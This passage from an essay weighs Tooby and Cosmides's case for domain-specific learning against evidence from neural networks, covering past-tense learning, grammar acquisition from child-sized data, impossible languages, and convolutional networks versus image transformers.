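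Suppose a network's inputs are a stone's colour and the date, and all its training examples come from before t, the date at which "grue" switches from green to blue. Because the network prefers insensitive rules, it ignores the date and predicts that emeralds will stay green. If the colour input is recoded as "grue" or "bleen" (blue before t and green afterwards), the network still ignores the date, but it predicts that emeralds will stay grue, which means that they will turn blue. The same preference therefore leads to different predictions depending on how the inputs are coded.

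There is a physical reason to prefer coding by green, though, because a camera needs a clock to detect grue but not to detect green. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about emeralds to build the camera.

Networks' preferences may also fit the world because engineers selected for them. Engineers have tried many designs and kept those that worked, so they may have selected a suitable bias without ever stating it, much as natural selection does in Tooby and Cosmides's theory. Networks need not prefer simple rules, since *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions some that researchers have designed to favour complex ones. If engineers did select the bias, it would count as domain-specific only if it worked for few subjects, and the results on tables suggest that it works for many.

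### Networks can also learn noise

Some networks that classify photographs well can also memorise randomly labelled photographs, getting every training label right but doing no better than chance on new photographs. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't stop them from learning extremely complex rules.

This is not a serious objection, because learning does not require a small hypothesis space. Mingard and colleagues' networks could represent all 2¹²⁸ rules on seven binary inputs. By the formula based on the number of hypotheses, they would need about 1,870 examples to get within 5% error, even though there are only 128 possible input combinations. Yet they learned simple rules from 64 examples. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a learner can keep every hypothesis available as long as it ranks them. They fitted curves with a polynomial of many terms and penalised higher powers more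 heavily. This learner did at least about as well as a simple polynomial when data were scarce and as a complex one when data were plentiful. Such a learner should memorise noise when nothing simpler fits.

A more worrying objection is that the simplest rule that fits may be wrong. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines rules whose inputs contain errors. The best predictor is then often a rule less sensitive to changes in the input than the true one, and a transformer tends to learn that rule instead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems such as vision, because they probably rely on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. Both objections seem right, and they apply to any learner whose data don't separate the true rule from a simpler one.

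### One design for every task

Goldblum and colleagues believe that one design can serve a great many subjects. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost by using such a design. A transformer applies a few fixed nonlinear functions to the numbers passing through it. The researchers let training reshape these functions for one task, then trained new networks from scratch with the resulting functions frozen.

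The altered networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. Most of the gains disappeared on other tasks, where many altered networks did worse than a standard transformer. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits reversed. The gains for English and computer code were smaller but carried over better. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better than code and are poorly suited to elementary arithmetic.

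Tooby and Cosmides would have predicted that a specialised method beats a general one in the domain it was designed for. They would be surprised by how little the specialised method gains on language, where the general design already does well. But transformers originated in research on translation, so part of their bias may suit language in particular. The results don't refute Goldblum and colleagues, whose argument only requires one design to be good at many things, not the best at each.

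### Whether simplicity is content

A preference for simple patterns would fail in most conceivable universes, so a learner that has it is not perfectly general in Tooby and Cosmides's sense. The learner has some information about our universe, but not about any particular subject, since the preference applies to verbs, flights and emeralds alike. Tooby and Cosmides held that even logic has a very thin frame, and they could call simplicity a slightly thicker one. In that case every learner does need a frame, but this need is no longer a reason to expect inborn knowledge of faces or kin.

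Critics of content-free learners have a better reply, which is that the preference for simple patterns is too weak to do much by itself. Untrained networks still produce mostly noise, and people had already chosen the columns of the tables that the image networks used. Simplicity also doesn't help when the data are missing. For example, Hamilton's rule about helping relatives is a very short formula, but nobody could learn it from one lifetime's experience.

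## Learning English grammar from examples

Tooby and Cosmides regarded language as a good test of general learners because its requirements are unusually clear. English speakers largely agree on which sentences are grammatical, whereas nobody can say exactly what a theory of marriage or religion should produce. Four-year-olds routinely produce grammatical sentences, and in 1992 no known general-purpose mechanism could learn to do the same. They added that general networks had failed even at the English past tense, "precisely because they lacked" machinery specialised for acquiring grammar. The network at the centre of that dispute is well documented, so we can check their explanation.

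### A network for 506 verbs

Regular English verbs form the past tense with one of three endings, depending on the verb's last sound: "t" as in "walked", "d" as in "jogged", or an extra syllable as in "patted". Irregular verbs form it in other ways, though many belong to small families such as "sing", "ring" and "drink". In *Learning the Past Tense*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) built a network that handled both kinds of verb without explicit rules.

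Because the network had a fixed number of input units and verbs differ in length, the researchers split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, so "came" became start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. The 35 sounds they distinguished make 42,875 such groups, too many for a computer of the time, so they described each sound by a few features, such as whether it is a vowel and whether the vocal cords vibrate. Each of the 460 input units stood for a sequence of three features. Another 460 output units represented the past tense, and every input unit connected to every output unit, for a total of 211,600 connections.

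All these connections started at zero, but the network was not a content-free learner. Rumelhart and McClelland chose features of speech that would make the regularities of the past tense easy to pick up. They also switched on some extra units for each word, so that what the network learned about one word would also apply to similar ones.

They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 more, most of them regular, and the network got worse at the common irregular verbs before it recovered. Children often go through a similar sequence, saying "came", then "comed", then "came" again. After 190 rounds of training on all 420 verbs, the network made almost no errors on them.

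Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training set. Its outputs included "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling". For 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, only the correct form scored above a threshold. For six others, including "jump" and "pump", no form did. For the remaining 18, at least one wrong form passed the threshold, such as "membled" for "mailed" or "toureder" for "toured", though in 12 of these cases the correct form passed too. They concluded that a child learning the past tense doesn't need to work out the rules, or even realize that there are any.

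### The objections of 1988

In *On Language and Connectionism*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince denied that the network had mastered the past tense. They counted 24 failures among the 72 new regular verbs and pointed out that no adult is stumped by the past tense of "soak".

Some of the trouble came from coding each word as the groups of three sounds it contains. The Australian language Oykangand has a word "albal", meaning straight, and a word "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight. Both contain the same groups, so the network could not have distinguished them. "Slit" and "silt" have no group in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds.

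Another complaint was that the network could not represent the general category "verb stem" and could only respond to the features of particular verbs. Someone who knows the regular rule can add the ending to any stem, however strange it sounds. *Generalisation of regular and irregular morphological patterns* (Prasada and Pinker, 1993) supported this complaint with invented verbs. People gave regular endings to odd ones like "ploamph" as well as to ordinary-sounding ones like "plip", but the 1986 network was much more likely to add the ending when the new verb resembled those it had trained on.

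Pinker and Prince also thought the network learned the past tense in too much isolation. The choice between "t" and "d" reflects a general pattern in English, in which consonants that end a word together are either all voiced or all voiceless. The same pattern determines whether the plural ending sounds like "s", as in "hawks", or "z", as in "dogs". They list about ten kinds of word ending that follow it. If each kind had its own network, each network would have to learn the pattern separately, and their agreement would be a coincidence.

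The network could also learn patterns that no known language uses. It could have learned to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as to copy the word unchanged. Pinker and Prince wanted a model of human learning to rule such patterns out.

They also gave a less flattering explanation of the network's childlike mistakes. Its performance on irregular verbs dipped when the researchers suddenly increased the number of verbs from 10 to 420. Children don't experience such a sudden change, because the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in the speech they hear stays about the same.

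### The past tense thirty years later

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the problem using a design developed for machine translation. One part of the network takes in the verb one sound at a time. A second part produces the past tense one sound at a time, using the first part's results as it goes. The network can handle words of any length, so it doesn't need groups of three sounds, and it represents "albal" and "albalbal" differently.

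This network started with no information about speech. Each sound was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the verbs that "p" and "k" take one ending while "b" takes another. Kirov and Cotterell used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept a tenth of them for the final test. After training, the network gave the correct past tense for 99.8% of the verbs it had trained on and 98.9% of the regular verbs it had not. Its mistakes on new regular verbs included "thun" for "thinned" and "drooled" for "drawled".

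The network got only 28.6% of the new irregular verbs right, but this is hardly a failure, since nobody could be expected to guess "threw" without having heard it. Instead it produced "throwed", as a child might. Most of the verbs it got right were similar to ones in the training set, such as "retold", which follows "told", and "slung", which follows "flung".

A second version of the network dealt with the complaint about isolation by learning the past tense, the past participle and the "-ing" and "-s" forms together. It reached the same accuracy in fewer rounds of training, presumably because the endings share patterns of sound. It still could not distinguish "write" from "right", which have different past tenses, because it received only the sounds. The childlike dip did not reappear across the irregular verbs as a whole, although for single verbs the network sometimes switched back and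 forth between two forms, such as "clung" and "clinged", before settling.

Kirov and Cotterell also tested a program that linguists had designed to learn explicit rules. It started with the features of speech sounds and a list of sound sequences that English forbids. It got every new regular verb right and every irregular verb wrong, including those in its training set. Its built-in knowledge therefore gave it an advantage of about one percentage point over the network on new regular verbs, but it did slightly worse over all the new verbs, scoring 94.5% to the network's 95.1%.

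These results contradict Tooby and Cosmides's diagnosis. The 1986 network had more knowledge of speech built into it than the 2018 network, so a lack of specialised machinery can't be the main reason it failed. Its specialised coding caused some of the failures. The newer network had a more suitable design, since it processes sounds in order, but order matters just as much in music or computer code. It also learned from about 3,200 verbs instead of 420, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the extra verbs.

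### What networks do with invented verbs

A network could form the past tense of real verbs correctly without learning it as people do. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson compare what the two theories predict about human learning. If people have a separate rule for regular verbs, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means. If they have something like a network, they should acquire the pattern gradually and apply it differently depending on how similar a verb is to familiar ones.

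Researchers can use invented verbs to test whether a learner can form past tenses it has not memorised. In a 2003 experiment, American speakers supplied past tenses for verbs such as "spling" and "rife". Kirov and Cotterell reported that their neural network's preferences matched the speakers' slightly better than a rule-learning program's did.

That finding did not hold up well. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 copies of the network from different random initial weights, half of them on a slightly larger list of verbs. All learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlation with people's answers on regular forms of invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. The 2018 paper's result was near the top of that range.

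If each copy is like one person, only the average of many copies should resemble the average of the speakers, so Corkery and colleagues then pooled 50 copies. The correlation for regular forms rose to 0.45, but for irregular forms it was only 0.19. The pooled networks favoured irregular forms too strongly, for example preferring "chound" as the past tense of "chind". The older rule-based program fitted people's behaviour best on six of eight measures. Stopping the training early improved the match with people, but the networks then got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right.

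The same study contains some of the best evidence that the networks had learned a general pattern. When the researchers examined the numbers the network used to represent each sound, they found the sounds had separated into three groups, one for each regular ending. The network had learned a distinction that Rumelhart and McClelland had to supply.

Newer designs have not closed the gap with people. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (February 2026) compared transformers with 107 native Spanish speakers, who had seen two forms of an invented verb and supplied a third. The transformers learned the irregular pattern, but none generalized as the speakers did. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) gave large language models a related test, asking for the plurals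 of 30 invented nouns in each of several languages. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is, probably because larger communities write more text.

Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) concluded that it was still unclear who had won the debate after 25 years. That still seems fair as a judgment about how people form the past tense. But Tooby and Cosmides had claimed that general networks could not solve the problem at all, and a network can solve it without answering as people do for the made-up verb "chind".

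### The poverty of the stimulus

One verb ending is a small part of a grammar, and the usual argument that general learners can't acquire the rest is the poverty of the stimulus. According to this argument, the speech children hear fits more than one set of rules, yet they settle on a particular set, so something in the child must favour that set.

Questions are the standard example. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. But "The dog that is barking is hungry" contains "is" twice. A child who had learned to move the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the one that belongs to the main clause. Both rules give the same result for short questions, which are by far the most common kind children hear. Yet when Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to ask longer questions in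 a 1987 experiment, the children made other mistakes but not this one.

If all this is right, the children need a bias towards rules about phrases over rules about word order, but that bias could be general. Dupre argues in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny* (2021) that if children needed only biases that affect all learning, there would be a clear sense in which language was not innate. A general tendency to look for parts made of smaller parts, which deep networks seem to have, might be enough to favour the rule about clauses.

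Whether a network has such a tendency depends on its design. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) cite an experiment in which several kinds of network learned from examples that fitted both a nested rule and a rule about linear order. Transformers tended towards the nested rule, while convolutional networks tended towards the linear one.

In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn the question rule from transcripts of adults talking to children. Their transformers and older types of network became good at predicting the transcripts, but the questions they formed fitted the rule of moving the first "is" better than the correct rule. This supports the poverty of the stimulus argument for networks that learn only from that amount of text. A child has more information, because she can also see what is being discussed and usually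 knows what the speaker is trying to find out.

### A child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much language a network can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Its organisers estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of twelve. Entrants may train on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a stricter category. The standard training text includes speech to children, film subtitles, stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

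The main grammar test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the car are missing" and "The keys to the car is missing". A network passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The test has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering topics including agreement, pronouns and the placing of question words. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time.

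The best entry in the 2024 round was GPT-BERT, a transformer trained partly to predict the next word and partly to fill in missing ones. It scored about 86% on the grammar test after training on 100 million words, and about 81% after 10 million. Grammar seems to be one of the easier things to learn from text, since the model did much worse on everyday facts. The 100-million-word version scored about 58% on a test of whether one situation makes better sense than another, where guessing would again give 50%.

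GPT-BERT learned grammar with no built-in categories such as noun, verb or clause, so the claim that no general network can learn grammar is false. However, engineers chose its design partly for its results on language. The people who produced its training text already had grammar, as do the people a child listens to. Its success therefore explains how a learner can pick up a grammar, but not how grammars came to exist.

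The scores do not mean that the network has matched a child. The network only has to choose between two sentences, while a child has to say what she means and understand the reply. Networks may also go through the same text many times, but a child cannot replay what she has heard. The organisers found that entries using more computation generally did better, and from 2025 they limited networks to ten passes through the text.

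Commercial models use far more. Few developers now disclose the amount, but the Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English that would be around 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the BabyLM limit. Someone who heard 7 million words a year would need nearly four million years to hear them all. This comparison exaggerates the difference in how well people and machines learn grammar, because the models are also learning chemistry, law and dozens of languages. Even so, a four-year-old has heard between about 8 and 28 million words, and no network trained on so few has come close to talking like a four-year-old. An inborn bias towards certain kinds of grammar is still a possible explanation for children's efficiency.

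### Giving a network a bias by training it first

If children learn grammar efficiently because of a bias, adding one to a network should reduce the text it needs. Designers can build a bias into the network's structure, but two groups instead added one by training the network on artificial languages before English.

In work published in 2025, Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths started from a Bayesian model, whose prior is the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. Their prior covered artificial languages built from simple operations, such as repeating a string or placing one string inside another, and gave simpler languages higher probabilities. Bayesian models of this sort can learn a pattern from a few examples, but they are impractically slow on real English.

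McCoy and Griffiths transferred the prior to a network by giving it practice at learning artificial languages drawn from that prior. For each language, they trained the network on a few strings and measured how well it predicted further strings. They then adjusted its initial weights so that the same amount of training would produce better predictions next time. After many languages, the initial weights favoured the kinds of pattern that were likely under the prior.

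The network could then learn new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an ordinary network needed far more. When the researchers also trained it on several million words of English spoken to children, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network.

Michael Hu and colleagues used a simpler method in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, also from 2025. They briefly trained transformers to predict strings of brackets, then trained them on ordinary text. To predict which bracket closes next, a network has to keep track of which ones are still open. Similarly, someone who hears "the keys to the car" must remember "keys" to choose "are" over "is". The best results came from strings in which different kinds of bracket could overlap instead of nesting.

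An ordinary transformer with a billion weights was trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of text. One of the same size that was trained on brackets first learned to predict text equally well with a third fewer tokens, counting the brackets, so training on brackets helped more than spending the same time on English. It also did better on tests of grammar. The researchers found that parts of the network that developed during the bracket training were still important for its grammar later.

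A reduction of a third is real but small compared with the gap between these networks and a child, since a billion tokens is still about thirty times what even a talkative family provides in four years. It is also debatable whether the bias is specific to language. Brackets have no meaning or parts of speech, and many things besides sentences consist of parts inside parts, but Hu and colleagues chose brackets because they resemble sentence structure. Chemla and Nefdt raise the same doubt about the Bayesian work that McCoy and Griffiths built on. Its operations look general, but unless someone shows that they describe other kinds of pattern equally well, the artificial languages may already have a linguistic structure. People chose the bias in both experiments, so to that extent they moved the built-in structure rather than eliminating it.

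### Languages that nobody speaks

Pinker and Prince's complaint about reversed words has grown into a dispute about whole languages. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing from them about how people learn. An impossible language might, for example, put a marker exactly four words after the verb. Real languages seem to place words according to phrases, never by counting words.

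Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered the BabyLM text to make several unnatural versions of English and trained small GPT-2 transformers on each. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence, others reversed part of each sentence, and others moved a marker on the verb four places to the right. The networks learned ordinary English best. Random shuffling made the text much harder to predict, while reversing words or moving the marker made a much smaller difference.

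The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the most interesting comparison was unfair. In the language with the counting rule, the marker was four words away from its verb, but in the control language it was right beside the verb. The networks might have had trouble with the distance. To find out whether counting itself is harder for them to learn, researchers would need a control in which the marker is about as far away but its position depends on a phrase. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect the result for shuffled text. However, shuffling destroys most of the information that neighbouring words provide, so almost any learner would find shuffled text harder.

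Two other studies from 2025 went beyond English and reached different conclusions. Xiulin Yang and colleagues used twelve languages and found that GPT-2 mostly learned a real language better than its distorted versions, but did not separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues tried a wider range of languages and distortions, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and distorted versions equally easily. The disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of languages and distortions. Both studies imply that any human-like bias in these networks is weaker than ours.

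It is also hard to tell which languages are impossible for humans to learn, because no one can raise a child on a shuffled language. Researchers mostly infer the limits of human learning from the languages that exist, but a pattern might be missing from those languages either because children can't learn it or because it would be inconvenient to speak. Chemla and Nefdt add that a network trained only on a real language also learns some patterns that no human language has, so its knowledge can differ from ours.

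A network that learns impossible languages easily is a bad model of the human child, but its success would count against Tooby and Cosmides's argument. If a network learns English well and learns backwards English just as well, it has learned without the particular biases that make human languages what they are, so those biases can't be necessary for learning a grammar. They might still be what lets a child learn one from so few words.

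## Image recognition and the structure engineers build in

Researchers can measure how much a built-in bias helps more exactly for photographs than for grammar, because two competing kinds of network learn from the same pictures. Convolutional networks have assumptions about pictures built into every layer, while image transformers have very few. Tooby and Cosmides also use vision as an example of a problem that data alone can't settle.

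### What a convolution assumes

A grey photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 50,176 pixels. If a network's first layer turns it into a new grid of the same size, and every number in that grid depends on every pixel through a separate weight, the layer has 50,176 × 50,176 weights, or about 2.5 billion. A convolutional layer removes nearly all of them by making two assumptions. The first is locality, the idea that nearby pixels belong together. Each new number then depends only on a small square of pixels, perhaps 3 × 3, which leaves 451,584 weights. The second is that a pattern is the same thing wherever it appears, so the layer uses the same nine weights at every position. A set of weights that detects vertical edges in one corner therefore detects them everywhere. Real layers have many such sets.

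A layer with all 2.5 billion weights could do the same calculation, with most of the weights at zero and the rest in repeating groups of nine. But it would have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the picture, from examples with edges in all those places. The assumptions save data because they let the layer apply what it learns from an example in one position to every other position.

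Engineers took part of this design from brains shaped by natural selection. Kunihiko Fukushima, who built an early network of this kind in 1980, modelled it on what neuroscientists had found in the visual cortex of cats.

### Between 9 and 90 million photographs

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested how well a network performs without most of these assumptions. They cut each photograph into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and gave the patches to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. A square photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a sequence of 196 patches. From the first layer on, each patch can receive information from any other, so the network has to learn which ones matter. They changed the text design as little as possible and copied the sizes of two of their three networks from BERT, a language model.

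Researchers trained networks on image collections of different sizes and measured their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Transformers trained only on ImageNet scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the larger transformers did worse than the smaller ones. After training on about 300 million photographs from a private Google collection, the best transformer reached 88.55%. A large convolutional network trained on the same collection reached 87.54% and used about four times as much computing.

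Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of the Google collection to find how much data a transformer needed to outperform a convolutional network. With 9 million photographs, the transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of about the same speed, but with 90 million or more it did better. For these two networks, data made up for the assumptions the transformer lacked somewhere between those sizes.

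The transformer seems to have learned some of the assumptions for itself. Each patch comes with a position code, a list of numbers that marks its place and starts out random. After training, neighbouring patches had similar codes, and so did patches in the same row or column. Hand-made codes that described the grid from the start did not improve results. In the early layers, some of the attention calculations drew almost entirely on nearby patches, as a convolution does. This local attention was less pronounced in hybrid networks that began with convolutional layers, presumably because those layers had already processed local information.

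Whether a transformer develops locality depends on how much data it is trained on relative to its size. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, describe an earlier study in which Maithra Raghu and colleagues found local attention in large transformers trained on 300 million photographs but not in those trained on ImageNet alone. A smaller transformer developed some local attention from ImageNet. The networks that developed local attention learned from their training data that nearby parts of a picture belong together. This is modest knowledge about one domain, but it conflicts with Tooby and Cosmides's claim that a learner's first domain-specific content must come from its architecture.

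### Convolutional networks keep pace

The idea that built-in assumptions hold a network back once data are plentiful has not held up well. Many researchers believed this, going further than Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias". Their 2020 comparison used a fairly old convolutional design, and *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) showed that an updated one matched or beat a leading type of transformer of similar size after training on a large image collection.

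In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled photographs. Their best network reached 90.4% on ImageNet, compared with 86.8% for the best network of the same family trained without extra photographs. Its main training run took about 110,000 hours of processor time. They estimated that a transformer that scored 90.2% would have needed about 120,000 hours on the same processors. The transformer results came from other studies, which used a slightly different collection of photographs, so the 0.2-point gap means little. But the assumptions built into convolution clearly did not stop the network from benefiting from more data.

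Transformers have since caught up with convolutional networks on smaller training sets. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an updated transformer on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs alone. It reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for an updated convolutional network of about the same size that needs slightly less computation per picture. In 2020, a transformer trained on the same photographs had trailed by several points, so the improvement came from changes to the design and training method rather than more data.

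Engineers now also combine the two designs. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a transformer with 7 billion weights and then taught smaller networks, some of them convolutional, to imitate it. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the large network learned from 1.689 billion pictures posted on Instagram. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) concludes that, for pictures of single cells, training on other pictures first and imitating a larger network matter more than the choice of design.

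The assumptions still help with some tasks. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained both designs on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans. The convolutional network was better at tracing the outlines of organs and tumours across 34 collections of scans, and the transformer was better at finding similar scans and writing reports. The transformer also had the best average rank at classifying scans, but its lead over the strongest rivals was within the margin of error. Making the transformer larger improved it substantially, while a larger convolutional network was not consistently better. The final transformer had more than six times as many weights as the convolutional network and took about 25 times as much processor time to train. Tracing an outline depends on exact local detail, so it makes sense that assuming locality would help most there.

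Built-in assumptions help a great deal when there are few pictures and no special training methods. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) still describes image transformers as fragile when the network or the dataset is small. With many pictures, general recognition is about the same with or without built-in assumptions. Structure and data can substitute for each other here, and doing without the structure takes much more data, but nowhere near exponentially more.

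### What image transformers still have built in

Image transformers have more built-in structure than their origin in text suggests. The network processes the 256 pixels of each patch together from the start. It also applies the same weights to every patch, which builds in convolution's assumption that a pattern is the same thing wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) tested how much these features contribute.

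Removing the position codes lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 82.8% to 81.2%, although the network then received the patches as an unordered set. The researchers also shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way before cutting it into patches, so that each patch contained pixels from all over the picture. Accuracy dropped to 57.6%. They suspect that shuffling does so much harm because it also undermines weight sharing. Each patch now draws its pixels from a different set of places, so weights that suit one patch no longer suit another.

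Nguyen and colleagues then removed the patches by treating each pixel as a separate word. On photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in 100 categories, this network scored 86.4%, compared with 83.7% for a network of the same size that used 2 × 2 patches. Its position codes start out random, so its initial structure does not indicate which pixels are neighbours. That structure would suit photographs whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same way just as well, whereas a convolutional network would lose most of its advantage. Locality is therefore useful but not necessary. The network still shared weights, and Nguyen and colleagues do not think anyone can yet remove both locality and weight sharing.

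Engineers keep patches mainly to reduce computation. Attention compares every item with every other, so 196 patches make 38,416 pairs, while 50,176 pixels make about 2.5 billion, or 65,536 times as many. But the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of items, so this is the kind of case in which Tooby and Cosmides conceded that more computation can compensate for less knowledge. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy kept rising as patches shrank, reaching 84.6% on ImageNet with 50,176 single-pixel patches.

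Position codes can also carry more information than recognition requires. Many language models use codes that give only the distance between two words. In the *ViT-5* experiments, Wang and colleagues noticed that a network with only this kind of code could not distinguish a photograph from a version with its patches in mirror-image order. The distinction hardly matters for recognising a cat, but the network would need it to tell which of two objects is on the left, so they kept a second code for absolute position.

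### What altered copies of pictures teach

Image transformers can now learn well from ImageNet largely because engineers train them on altered copies of the photographs. The training program crops each picture at random, mirrors it, changes its colours or blends it with another. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the mirrored copy keeps its label. The network learns from these examples that mirroring and position don't affect the answer, although a designer could have built that knowledge into the network instead.

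In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) measured how much extra data altering the training pictures can replace. With the right alterations, plus measures that keep a network from memorising its examples, transformers trained on ImageNet did about as well as the same networks trained on unaltered pictures from a collection ten times larger, using about the same amount of computation. In one comparison, one network went through ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs 300 times, with different alterations each time, while the other went through 13 million photographs 30 times. But with about 3,000 photographs of pets, no amount of training from scratch came close to the accuracy of a network that had first learned from a large collection.

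Santiago Toledo and Martínez show that altering training pictures in a particular way can give a network a bias towards local details. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 pictures and measured how far its attention reached, as a fraction of the picture's diagonal. With ordinary training, the most local attention calculation had an average reach of 0.316. When they pasted rectangles from one training picture into another (CutMix), the figure fell to 0.021. This may be because a network that sees only part of each object has to recognise it from local details. Another set of alterations raised accuracy just as much, from 48.5% to about 55%, but only reduced the reach to 0.254. They trained each version only once, and larger networks may behave differently from the small one they used.

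Training on altered copies of pictures mostly moves the engineer's knowledge from the network's design into the data. The engineer still has to know that mirroring is harmless for cats but not for letters, since a mirrored "b" is a "d". However, *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) reports that even alterations unrelated to any real variation in the pictures improved learning. Some of the benefit therefore comes from making memorisation harder, which takes no knowledge of pictures.

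The labels move more of the built-in structure into the data, because people had to sort over a million photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. DINOv3 learns without labels, but its developers still chose its pictures carefully. In a short test run, they compared training on a raw collection with training on one that a program had selected by grouping similar pictures. The model trained on the raw collection scored 63.3 at finding photographs of the same Paris landmark, and the one trained on the selected collection scored 85.2, though accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. People had also taken the photographs, usually of things they thought worth looking at.

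### Selection among designs

Chemla and Nefdt treat engineers' choice among networks as a second optimisation process on top of training. They estimate that labs and companies have tested millions of language models over a few decades. Engineers kept the models that scored well on standard tests and built new ones from those. A test therefore shapes the networks even if nobody trains on it, because engineers abandon the designs that fail it. Chemla and Nefdt compare this to natural selection, though they grant that evolution, unlike engineers, is blind.

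Chemla and Nefdt conclude that a language model's success can't be evidence against inborn structure in people. To show that a learner needs no bias for language, researchers would have to pick learners at random from those without one and find that they still learn language as people do, from the same input. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this. Their argument applies at least as well to image networks, since engineers have ranked them by their ImageNet scores for more than a decade.

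This kind of selection can supply only a limited amount of information. If engineers test a million designs and keep the best, their choice adds at most about 20 bits, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item from about a million. The choices accumulate because each round can start from the previous winner, so 30 rounds could single out one design from 10¹⁸⁰ after only 30 million tests. But those rounds add only 600 bits, about as much as 75 typed characters. ImageNet's labels can hold up to 13 million bits, because there are 1.3 million of them and a choice among 1,000 categories takes about ten bits. Selection on this scale could settle some broad questions, such as how many layers to use, but 600 bits are too few to store what a dog looks like.

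This calculation leaves out what engineers already know about pictures or language, which shapes the candidate designs before any selection takes place. A single bit of selection can also have a large effect. Choosing between convolution and full connection takes only one bit, and choosing convolution replaced 2.5 billion weights with nine. The limit therefore shows that selection did not supply detailed content, but it does not show that selection was unimportant.

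The range of subjects that one design can handle is better evidence. BERT's layer sizes worked on photographs, though nobody had selected them for that. In 2023, researchers at Meta described ESM-2, a transformer that learned to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. It learned enough from this task to help predict proteins' three-dimensional shapes. If selection had filled the transformer with assumptions about sentences, it should have done badly on both photographs and proteins.

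A follower of Tooby and Cosmides could point out that specialised designs often still perform better. AlphaFold 2, the 2021 Google DeepMind system that made protein shapes widely predictable, has parts built for the geometry of proteins and was more accurate than the system based on ESM-2. The transformer also keeps some traces of having been selected for language. Wang and colleagues tested two refinements in *ViT-5*, a learned scale on each layer's output and a gating component common in language models. The scale alone raised accuracy from 83.86% to 84.16% and the gate alone raised it to 83.94%, but together they lowered it to 83.70%. Improvements therefore don't simply add up, and what suits words may not suit pictures. But these differences are a fraction of a percentage point, so most of what makes the design work must be common to both.

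Chemla and Nefdt are right that a transformer is not a typical learner. But selection produced a design that works for text, photographs and proteins, rather than the domain-specific starting content that Tooby and Cosmides thought necessary. Two quite different designs also perform about equally well on photographs, which suggests that good designs are not extremely rare.

### Specialised parts that form in training

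Chemla and Nefdt also doubt that a network that handles many subjects must handle them all in the same way. An engineer could take two networks, each the best at a different task, and put them inside a larger network with a mechanism that recognises the type of input and sends it to the right one. Current networks are so large that training might produce such an arrangement without anyone planning it. So the fact that one network does both tasks is no evidence against separate parts inside it. Chemla and Nefdt think it is hard to show whether such parts exist, in a network or in a brain.

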